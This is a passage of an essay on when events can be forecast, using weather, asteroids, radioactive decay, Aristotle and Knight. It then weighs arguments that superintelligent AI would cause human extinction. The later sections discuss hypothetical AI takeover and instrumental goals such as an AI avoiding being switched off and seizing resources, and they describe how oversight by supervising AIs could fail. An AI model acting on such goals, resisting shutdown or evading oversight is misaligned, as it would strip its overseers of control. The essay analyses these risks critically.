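Frequencies are still useful for events too far ahead to forecast individually. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but records show how often it rains there in July.

Hurricane forecasts have improved a lot within the forecast horizon. Three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model are now on average as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In October 2026 conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The hurricane came ashore there, near Destin, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

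One storm is little evidence, but the model also did well over most of the season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for forecasts up to early September. DeepMind's storm track forecasts beat the center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equal at predicting storm strength. The model's forecasts sometimes jump from one run to the next, as they did for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii. The center's forecasters change theirs more gradually and accept some loss of accuracy, because officials need steady forecasts to decide on evacuations.

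These forecasts combine knowledge of how storms develop with a count of outcomes. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a system that learned from global weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms and now generates 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone, up from 50 the year before. If 200 of the 1,000 bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecaster can start from a probability of 20% and check over many storms whether events given that probability happen about 20% of the time. The larger number helps most with rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from about 60% of sets of 50 futures, but a set of 1,000 should contain about ten.

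The success of AI weather models also shows the risk of declaring something unpredictable too soon. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) recalls an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures after training on about 40 years of data. The estimate ruled out one method, which was to find a past state of the whole atmosphere that closely matched the present one, but people took it to rule out data-driven forecasting in general.

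Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models succeed partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions usually affect large weather patterns without reproducing their rapidly growing errors. When the researchers ran one model, Pangu-Weather, in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small errors grew much faster and its useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, but the researchers found the same pattern in a simplified system where they could control how much detail the training data contained, so more detail can make a forecast worse. The models have also failed to forecast extremes more severe than any in their training data, a weakness that matters for forecasting catastrophes.

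Even the two-week limit on weather forecasts may not hold in principle. Vonich and Hakim took forecasts for every day of 2020 and used the weather that followed to work out which small changes to the starting conditions would have given the best results. On a subset of these dates, the corrected forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Forecasters can't use this method to predict the weather, because finding the corrections requires knowing the outcome. The corrections also helped much less in a different weather model, where they reduced errors by at most 21%, so part of the gain came from compensating for the first model's faults.

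### Quantum events and a less certain future

Radioactive decay sets a stricter limit on prediction. An atom of uranium-238 has an even chance of decaying within about 4.5 billion years, and physicists know of nothing about the atom that would show when it will decay. Most take this to mean that no hidden cause exists. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but none lets anyone predict the moment of decay. Chance has remained here after a century of very successful physics, although Laplace expected it to disappear as knowledge grew. Yet the rate at which large numbers of atoms decay is so reliable that geologists use it to date rocks.

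Those dates are part of a history opposite to Laplace's. *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (Moynihan, 2026) argues that modern science greatly enlarged the range of things people regard as contingent, including humanity's survival. Ancient writers commonly assumed that time had no beginning and that everything possible had already happened and would happen again. Plato wrote that the human race had often been destroyed and would be again, but on this view it always came back. Nobody could conceive of extinction as permanent until naturalists had assembled a worldwide fossil record and found that lost species did not return.

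Moynihan borrows a distinction from physics to explain the change. An ergodic system eventually revisits all its possible states, so an accident makes no lasting difference to it. A non-ergodic system can enter a state it never leaves, and extinction is such a state for a species. He uses "Deep Possibility" for the modern recognition that far more could happen than ever will. Computer simulation contributed to this recognition by showing how many different courses the same system might have taken.

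Moynihan attributes to Aristotle the view that whatever is possible happens at some time, and cites Aristotle's belief that every art and science had been developed and lost infinitely often. *Future Trajectories*, an extract from Moynihan's earlier book *X-Risk*, argues that this view implies every plausible danger has already occurred, which leaves no room for a catastrophe that nobody survives. But Aristotle also wrote that a cloak that could be cut up may wear out first, so he seems to have allowed that some possibilities never come about. Moynihan's reading fits Aristotle's views on the history of civilisation better than his account of single events.

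Moynihan's thesis is compatible with the successes of Halley and Bernoulli, because scientists can explain more events while also discovering that more of the world could have turned out differently. But the thesis undermines the hope that forecasters will have fewer surprises to worry about as knowledge grows, since scientists also discover new ways for things to go wrong. Human extinction could happen only once, so forecasters can't estimate its probability by counting earlier cases and have to reason from its possible causes.

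Comets show that the probability of an event can sometimes be estimated without past cases to count. Once astronomers knew that comets orbit the sun, they could see that one might hit the Earth. Halley suggested in 1694 that such a collision had caused the biblical flood. Laplace had no record of any impact, but he considered how comets move and judged a collision in any one century very unlikely. He added that this small probability could become very great over enough centuries.

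## The three classes as a test of whether an event can be forecast

Astronomers could predict the return of Halley's comet because they knew what moved it, and annuity sellers could price a life because someone had counted deaths. Together with Aristotle's account of accidental causes, these two grounds for a forecast give a test of whether anyone has good reason to put a probability on an event. The forecaster asks four questions in order:

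1. Is the event defined well enough for people to tell afterwards whether it happened?
2. Is there an agreed generating mechanism, meaning a process that produces such events, and does it fix whether this one happens?
3. If not, does the event have a stable frequency in a relevant reference class?
4. If neither, does the event depend on independent causes meeting?

If a known mechanism determines an event, the event is certain and the forecaster can calculate it. An event with a stable frequency can be forecast whether it is common or rare. This differs from Aristotle, who would deny that there is any science of where a roulette ball lands. If the answer to all the questions after the definition is no, people don't yet know enough to classify the event, just as the doctors didn't when they had not noticed the new moon's effect on their patients.

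*What Can Be Forecast?*, a reference entry on forecasting, similarly says that predictability depends on how well people understand the factors behind an event and how much variation they can't explain. Tomorrow's sunrise is therefore easy to forecast and exchange rates very hard.

### Applying the questions

Even everyday forecasts can fail the question about definition. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained on 40% of similar past days. It could also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day or over 40% of the area. On either of these last two readings, some rain is almost certain.

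Specialists have to broadly agree on the mechanism, because otherwise each will calculate a different answer. The mechanism also has to be under way, since the law of gravity alone doesn't show that an asteroid is coming. If no mechanism fixes the event, that shows only that the event isn't certain. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle describes a fallacy that helps defendants in court, which is arguing that the accuser's conclusion is improbable because it is not inevitable.

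A frequency can mislead if it comes from the wrong reference class. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight repeats an example about American soldiers in the Philippines, who died at a lower rate than the general population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines was healthier, because the general population includes infants and old people. Narrowing the class helps only up to a point. Knight observed that if people were exactly alike and in identical circumstances, they would all die at once or none would, and there would be no meaningful frequency. The frequency must also hold steady, and Leibniz objected to Bernoulli that it might not.

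A meeting of independent causes can sometimes be forecast. Suppose the creditor visits the market on one day in ten and the debtor, independently, on one day in twenty. Both will be there on about one day in 200. Anyone who knows the two rates can work this out, even if the men have never met there. But the calculation requires a rate for each cause and good reason to think the causes are independent, so someone who has never heard of the debtor can't do it.

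### An asteroid on a collision course

On 6 October 2008 an astronomer in Arizona discovered a boulder a few metres across heading for the Earth. *Asteroid 2008 TC3 Strikes Earth* (Chesley, Chodas and Yeomans, 2008) describes what followed. Within an hour of receiving the first data, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory predicted that the asteroid would enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan at about 02:46 GMT the next morning. The Minor Planet Center, which collects observations of asteroids, put the probability that it would reach the Earth at about 99.9%, according to Johnston's Archive's *2008 TC3 impact, 7 October 2008* (2008). The asteroid exploded over northern Sudan at the predicted time. The crew of a KLM flight over Chad, alerted by the airline's dispatcher, saw the flash.

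Asteroids of this size hit the Earth several times a year, but nobody had predicted an impact before. The yearly rate would have been almost useless for predicting what would happen that night. The forecasters instead used the laws of motion and measurements of the asteroid's position, which eventually numbered about 570. The same method would work for an asteroid large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, although no such impact has happened in recorded history. An unprecedented event can therefore be nearly certain.

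A mechanism can also fix an event long before anyone knows the outcome. According to Parolari (2026), in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, the asteroid 2024 YR4 once had a more than 3% chance of hitting the Earth, and later a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026, and NASA (2026) ruled out the lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km from the Moon's surface. NASA explained that its knowledge of the orbit had improved and that the orbit had not shifted. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the new data rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

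The 4.3% was a reasonable forecast even though the asteroid was going to miss. It reflected how many of the paths that fitted the observations hit the Moon. ScienceAlert notes that further observations usually rule out an impact, as they did for the asteroid Apophis.

A probability of this kind can rise shortly before it drops to zero. Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to pass anywhere in a strip 100 times as wide as the target, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements halve the strip's width and the target is still inside it, the chance rises to 2%. The next measurement may then leave the target outside the strip.

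### Radioactive decay

Physicists can't predict when one uranium-238 atom will decay, but they can predict very precisely how many atoms in a gram will decay in a given period. A gram contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, and about 12,400 of them decay each second. Because the atoms decay independently, the typical variation in the count is about its square root, which is 111, or 0.9%. Over a day, the count is about 1.07 billion and the typical variation is about 33,000, or 0.003%.

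Knight pointed out that uncertainty is smaller for groups of cases than for single ones. But it matters whether the cases are independent. A record of house fires gives a much less reliable forecast for 10,000 wooden houses if they stand side by side, because one fire can spread to the rest.

Even the forecast for a single atom is well founded, although it gives only a 50% chance of decay over billions of years. An event can therefore be random and still be forecast. Decay also fits Aristotle's scheme poorly, because it is irregular but doesn't come from separate causes happening to coincide.

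### How the description changes the class

The creditor and the debtor have a one in 200 chance of both being at the market on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 84%. It is a chance event if both are there today, but for the most part both will be there on some day this year. In *Physics*, Aristotle advises matching general effects to general causes and particular effects to particular causes, so a sculptor is the cause of statues and this sculptor is the cause of this statue. Similarly, knowing what generally leads to wars may support a forecast that some war will break out, but not that one will break out on a particular day.

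#### Chains of steps

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each step is a probable event in Aristotle's sense, but the plan usually fails, as would one with only seven steps.

In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle remarks that one or two steps towards a goal are easy, but that the difficulty grows with the number of steps. This creates a problem for his theory of proof, in which premises that hold for the most part lead to conclusions that also hold for the most part. The chance that all the premises hold together can fall as their number grows, so a conclusion that depends on enough of them may not hold for the most part.

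The calculation is valid only if each step has a 90% chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If 90% is the success rate of each step taken separately, the chance of completing all ten could be anything from 0 to 90%. It would be 90% if, for example, nine in ten attackers could complete every step and the rest could complete none.

Second attempts also make a large difference. If an attacker can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time. A long list of necessary steps is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, unless someone has checked whether the steps depend on the same skills and whether a failure is final.

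#### Many routes to one result

Having many routes to the same result has the opposite effect. If 100 independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Agathon's joke about improbable things relies on this arithmetic. Aristotle's warning about the joke also holds, because each particular route still has only a 1% chance.

This result also depends on independence. If all 100 routes require the same flaw in the same AI model, so that either all of them occur or none do, the chance that at least one occurs is still 1%. If no two routes can occur together, the chance is 100%. The result depends just as much on the estimate for each route. If each independent route has a 0.1% chance instead, the chance that at least one occurs falls to about 10%. Listing 100 ways for a disaster to happen provides no evidence that each has a 1% chance.

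Gasiola and colleagues find a similar problem in the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across users and time.

Suppose that one interaction in ten billion leads to a serious injury and that people have a billion interactions a day. The chance of an injury is then about 10% on any given day and almost 100% over a year. A company could report the one in ten billion and a critic the near certainty, and both reports would be true. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation of probability that suits them, since the Act leaves much of the assessment to them.

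### Knight's risk and uncertainty

Aristotle's chance events are easy to confuse with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give a well-founded probability. Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't know this, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to any such group. One of his examples is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory.

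Knight's distinction depends on what people know about the probability distribution, whereas Aristotle's depends on how the event comes about. An event can therefore fall into almost any combination of Knight's and Aristotle's categories.

| Event | Aristotle | Knight | Basis for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 TC3 hits the Earth | Certain | Risk | The asteroid's orbit |
| High summer is hot | Probable | Risk | Weather records |
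| A son loves his father | Probable | Uncertainty, unless someone has counted | General experience |
| A roulette ball lands on 17 | Chance | Risk | The design of the wheel and past spins |
| The creditor meets his debtor | Chance | Uncertainty, unless someone knows both men's habits | Usually none |

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always form a class if they interpret similarity loosely enough. He also accepted that a unique case poses no problem if someone can calculate a real probability for it, as astronomers later did for the asteroid 2008 TC3.

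Knight saw that a class can also group one person's judgments instead of similar events. A manufacturer who has usually been right has some reason to trust their next decision, even if no earlier decision was much like it. Forecasters rely on the same idea when they judge a forecast about AI by the forecaster's calibration on other questions.

People can still state a probability under Knightian uncertainty. Knight thought that when people face a single case, whether they can measure the uncertainty makes no practical difference, because they treat their own estimate like any other odds. The number rests on their judgment, and whether it is useful for an unprecedented catastrophe is a separate question.

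An event whose frequency is unknown today may have a known frequency once people collect enough data. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) uses a scale of five levels, from complete certainty to ignorance that no data could reduce. It counts a situation as risk even if the probabilities are unknown, provided that statistics could reveal them. A new drug's rate of side effects would be risk on this scale, because a large enough trial could measure it. Knight's uncertainty is at the fourth level, where data help only to a limited extent and probabilities express beliefs.

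### Randomness, ignorance and events nobody has imagined

Forecasters often distinguish randomness in the world from lack of knowledge. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (Lawson, 2024) explains that better observations and models can reduce a lack of knowledge but not inherent randomness. The decay of an atom is random in this sense, while the 4.3% impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 came entirely from lack of knowledge. Good forecasts were possible in both cases, but a lack of knowledge can also make a good forecast impossible, for example when experts disagree about the mechanism itself.

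The distinction is less clear for chaotic systems such as the weather. Lawson counts chaos as a source of inherent randomness, but Lorenz's equations contained nothing random, and better measurements extend weather forecasts a little.

Where there are no grounds for assigning a probability, Lawson suggests saying how possible an event is, which is easier. Possibility theory gives an event A two numbers between 0 and 1, a possibility Π(A) and a necessity N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). If A and its opposite are both fully possible, A has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. These values express complete ignorance more clearly than a probability of 50%, which could also describe a fair coin. But they are compatible with any outcome, so nobody can check afterwards whether the forecast was good.

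Lawson uses Nassim Taleb's term "black swans" for events that are unprecedented or that nobody has imagined. It would be better to distinguish the two. A giant asteroid impact would be unprecedented in human history, but astronomers can define it and calculate whether a known asteroid will cause one. Nobody can define an event that no one has thought of. Knight mentioned "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

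A broad enough description, such as "more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years," can still include events that nobody has imagined. A forecaster who considers only the known pathways will therefore tend to give too low a probability, much as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its yield because they left out the contribution of lithium-7. It is hard to say how much to add for the missing causes, since nobody can count them.

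### How bad the event would be

The test leaves out severity. People may have more reason to prepare for a terrible event they cannot usefully forecast than for a trivial one they can forecast very well.

One common way to include severity, which Gasiola and colleagues call expected risk, is to multiply the probability of each event by the harm it would do and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E),

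where P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. A 90% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people gives 900 expected deaths. A one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million gives 80,000, so by this measure the catastrophe is almost 90 times as serious.

The formula needs a probability, and for some events nobody has good grounds to state one. Gasiola and colleagues also object that the formula can class an extremely severe harm as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. They describe a "severity-first" alternative, in which a regulator ranks AI systems by the harm they could do and estimates probabilities only for the worst. They think the AI Act implicitly works this way. It bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, without requiring an estimate of how probable the harm is.

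A regulator can start a severity-first assessment without a forecast. But almost any story that ends in human extinction gets the highest score for severity, so the regulator needs some idea of probability to choose which dangers to work on.

Severity also affects how useful a good probability is. An insurer who knows that one house in 1,000 burns down each year can pay for that house with the premiums from all the others. Knight thought sensible people rarely treat a case as completely isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake. Human extinction would be an isolated case, because no other cases could offset the loss and no one would be left to compensate.

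## Loss of control, and the argument that it is certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every human being will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. By superintelligence they mean AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively". If they are right, extinction would follow from building one almost as reliably as an impact follows from an asteroid's orbit, so it would be very nearly a certain event in Aristotle's sense.

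### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls about where things will end up from hard calls, such as how a superintelligence would kill people, which they don't claim to know. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two of their examples. It is easy to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. Their book's online supplement, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, adds the example of the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

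Aristotle's thirsty man is a similar case, since he is certain to die but how he will die is not settled. Not knowing how a catastrophe would happen is therefore not in itself an objection to calling it certain. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that it is a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because nobody knows the details. A lottery ticket has two possible outcomes, winning and losing, but its chance of winning is far below 50%.

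These examples are easy calls for reasons that don't apply to superintelligence. Physicists agree on why ice melts, anyone can work out a lottery's odds from its rules, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the prediction depends entirely on the argument for it. Easy calls can also fail. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that should have killed her. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%, which is still short of certainty.

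### The argument and its critics

The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone has five premises:

1. It will pursue goals persistently and find ways around obstacles.
2. Present methods will not give it the goals its makers intend.
3. Almost any other goal will give it reasons to do things that kill everyone.
4. It will be able to do them.
5. People will not get a second chance to correct its goals.

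MIRI argues that AI needs persistent goals to do long tasks, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Companies are trying to build AI that can do this because it would be so useful. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI has a goal, they mean only that it acts as if it wanted something, the way the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wanted to win. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, quotes the philosopher Gallow, who asks why an agent couldn't be intelligent without having any desires. Perhaps it could, but Cappelen and colleagues think companies would not stop at systems indifferent to human affairs, because they want systems that do useful work. This makes goal-directed AI likely, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence would pursue its goals as single-mindedly as a chess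 program.

#### Whether the goals would be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim for. They mainly compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented ice cream. Training might similarly produce a goal that matches what the developers want until the system has new options.

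Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. A critic in the discussion of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* accepts the comparison with evolution as an aid to intuition but not as decisive, because evolution and reinforcement learning differ. MIRI answers that engineers can only check how a system behaves. For example, a tiger trained not to eat its keeper doesn't share the keeper's wish to stay alive, and it may attack when it gets hungry enough.

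The tiger example shows that good behaviour doesn't prove good goals, but not how often training produces dangerous ones. MIRI says that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and compares them to losing "lottery tickets". If training picked goals at random, that would be enough to determine the odds. But developers try to make some goals more likely than others, and people disagree about how well they succeed.

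Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a period in which AI systems are clever enough to help but still safe enough to use.

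#### Whether it would kill everyone

MIRI gives several reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people even without hating them. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, and people depend on both to survive. People could also build a rival superintelligence. Even if people posed no threat, the AI's rapidly growing industry could release enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

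A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths is closer to 50% than to 99%. The commenter guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth or a trillionth, so even slight concern for people might save them.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most kinds of slight concern for people would turn out badly. An AI might alter people to suit its other preferences, put their minds into a simulation, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. These are illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to care about people even this much. Each of these futures might be an existential catastrophe, but people survive in some form in all of them, so the reply supports a weaker conclusion than the book title's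 claim that everyone dies.

#### Whether it would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to manage with fewer experiments.

Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. He points out that more careful companies and laboratories could have stopped Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, at several of the obstacles it gets past. Billions of other AI agents might oppose it too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work, although this helps it less if the same defence would stop them all.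 Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but doubts that an AI would certainly choose to.

#### Whether people would get a second chance

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the book's supplement, argues that developers can't align a superintelligence the way engineers usually improve machines, by watching them fail. They have to align the AI before it is able to kill everyone, and the alignment has to last after it gains that ability, which they can't safely test. The supplement compares this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country, when he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still remove him.

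*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence. In the comments, an alignment researcher argues that there will be many generations of AI systems, each with more responsibility than the last. If these systems had bad goals, the researcher argues, people would see increasingly large failures long before any system could take over. They would have many chances to fix the problem, though they might miss them all. Another commenter adds that a change of conditions doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

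Defenders of the book reply that the gap exists however gradually people cross it. A system that can't yet take over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that can. In the supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* also argues that warnings don't help people who don't know how to respond to them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* thinks even three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely and much harder to analyse.

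Both sides expect conditions to change, but they disagree about how much of what engineers learn from weaker systems will still apply, and no experiment has settled this. An event counts as certain under the test only if specialists broadly agree on the mechanism that determines it. They don't agree here, so nobody can calculate the outcome as astronomers calculated the path of the asteroid 2008 TC3. The argument may still be right, but someone who gives each of its five premises a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, is left with a 59% chance that all five are true.

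### Whether anyone will build it

The book's central claim is a conditional one about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, so it could be true even if nobody ever does. Similarly, Aristotle's thirsty man will die by violence if he goes out, but he may stay at home.

Yudkowsky and Soares separately forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". In Kraus's summary, they argue that some companies are openly trying to build it and expect large profits, that AI can speed up AI research, and that no law of physics prevents a machine from thinking better than a brain. MIRI adds that AI has often passed human ability quickly once it got close. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from untrained to better than every human player in three days.

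Cappelen and colleagues discuss the main doubts, which are that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing and that developers may run out of human-written text to train on. They answer that a machine could at least think like a person but much faster, and that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be dangerous enough. They also think a data shortage is more likely to delay AI by decades than by millennia.

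"At some point" isn't a date, so this prediction is not yet a forecast. Anyone who wants one has to multiply:

P(built and everyone dies) = P(built) × P(everyone dies | built).

Here "built" means that someone builds a superintelligence with roughly present methods by a given date. If the probability of extinction once it is built is 95%, a 40% chance of building it gives a 38% chance of extinction by this route, and an 80% chance gives 76%. Two people can accept every premise of the book and still make very different forecasts, because they disagree about governments, companies and how hard the engineering is.

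MIRI's own figure is also conditional. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. They want the world to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down advanced AI projects, and then halt progress towards superintelligence. People who quote the 90% without its condition present MIRI's argument for this policy as a prediction that it will fail.

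### Instrumental goals and hypothetical necessity

The premise that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to harm people depends on the idea of instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. People pursue money for this reason, and an AI system might avoid being switched off for the same reason. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to ask what kind of thing these goals are.

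Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts, whose purposes come from the people who make and use them. A bed's purpose doesn't come from its wood, but the bed must be stable and roughly level if anyone is to sleep on it. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity, and his example is a saw, which must be made of iron if it is to cut. Similarly, if developers train a system to plan far ahead and deploy it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to do its task, even though nobody asked it to acquire them.

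On this reading, a forecaster who knows a system's purpose, how far ahead it plans and where it works can predict the kind of behaviour it will show, even if it has never misbehaved. The prediction holds only if the system has that purpose, and it is weaker when the behaviour would be useful for the purpose but not necessary. An AI system can summarise a report without controlling a power station, for example. Hypothetical necessity is therefore a better basis for predictions about ambitious, open-ended goals than about small tasks, and for many goals it supports predicting only a tendency.

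Fourie's second reading is that some instrumental goals have accidental causes. Training data, a user's request and a limit in the computing infrastructure may combine in a way no designer foresaw, much as the creditor and debtor met while on separate errands. Fourie thinks this may be closer to spontaneity than to luck, because nobody's purpose was directed at the combination. Nobody can anticipate every such combination, so developers can't fully predict or eliminate the resulting goals. A forecaster might still estimate how often these goals appear, if the systems and their uses stay similar enough for the rate to hold.

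Fourie doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The paper concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, for example by limiting how far ahead systems plan, instead of trying to remove them as if they were software bugs.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument combines something like both readings, though they don't use Aristotle's terms. They think a superintelligence's final goal will be as hard to guess as the human taste for ice cream would have been for an observer millions of years ago. They still call the outcome easy to predict because they think nearly all such goals require control over the world's resources. Their argument therefore depends mostly on hypothetical necessity. This can show why a superintelligence would want power, but extinction follows only if sparing people would also get in the way of its goals, and critics think it might interfere very little.

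### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for existential risk to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe how humanity could survive, giving two ways each premise could fail. AI may never become powerful enough because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because people ban the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do (oversight).

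They treat these as four layers of safety, of which only one has to work. They use "destroy" loosely, to include a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The period is a few thousand years, which makes oversight especially difficult. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years.

The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer fails 90% of the time, all four fail about 66% of the time. If each fails half the time, that drops to about 6%. The table gives the paper's five examples, with the chance that each layer succeeds once the earlier ones have failed.

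| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Small changes to every layer make a large difference. If the pessimist's layers fail 80% of the time instead of 90%, the result falls from 66% to 41%. Someone who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of success should put the risk anywhere from about 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316.)

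The model also shows how much confidence MIRI's figure requires. MIRI assumes no aggressive policy response, which roughly amounts to removing the ban layer. The other three layers would then have to fail about 96.5% of the time on average for the chance of destruction to be 90%.

#### How the layers depend on one another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no information should give oversight less than a 50% chance of working once alignment has failed. People will probably use AI to supervise AI, which works only if the supervising AI is aligned. If such methods account for half of oversight's chance of success, that chance falls from 50% to 25% when alignment fails, and the probability of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Grossi also counts a ban on research as a crude form of oversight, and this is no longer available once a cultural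 plateau has failed. If there are three equally likely kinds of oversight and only one is still available, the probability of destruction is about 10.4%.

Cappelen and colleagues' formula already allows for this, because it uses the chance that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have. Grossi objects to the numbers people put into it. People can easily treat oversight as independent of alignment and forget that whatever made alignment fail may also have made most of the supervisors fail.

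A failed attempt at one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident frightens people into cutting funds for AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. People would then understand it less well and be worse at controlling it. Cappelen and colleagues describe how a successful attempt could also weaken another layer. A safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030 might prevent the public alarm that would have led to a ban, leaving people exposed to a more powerful system in 2040.

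Grossi's most damaging point is that the result depends on how one counts ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding one layer for these, with a 50% chance of success, halves the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%. Dividing that layer into four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, lowers the figure to 0.39%, even though nothing in the world has changed. The model is useful for finding where two people disagree, but its output is not a well-founded probability unless they have independent grounds for the inputs.

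### Misbehaviour in tests

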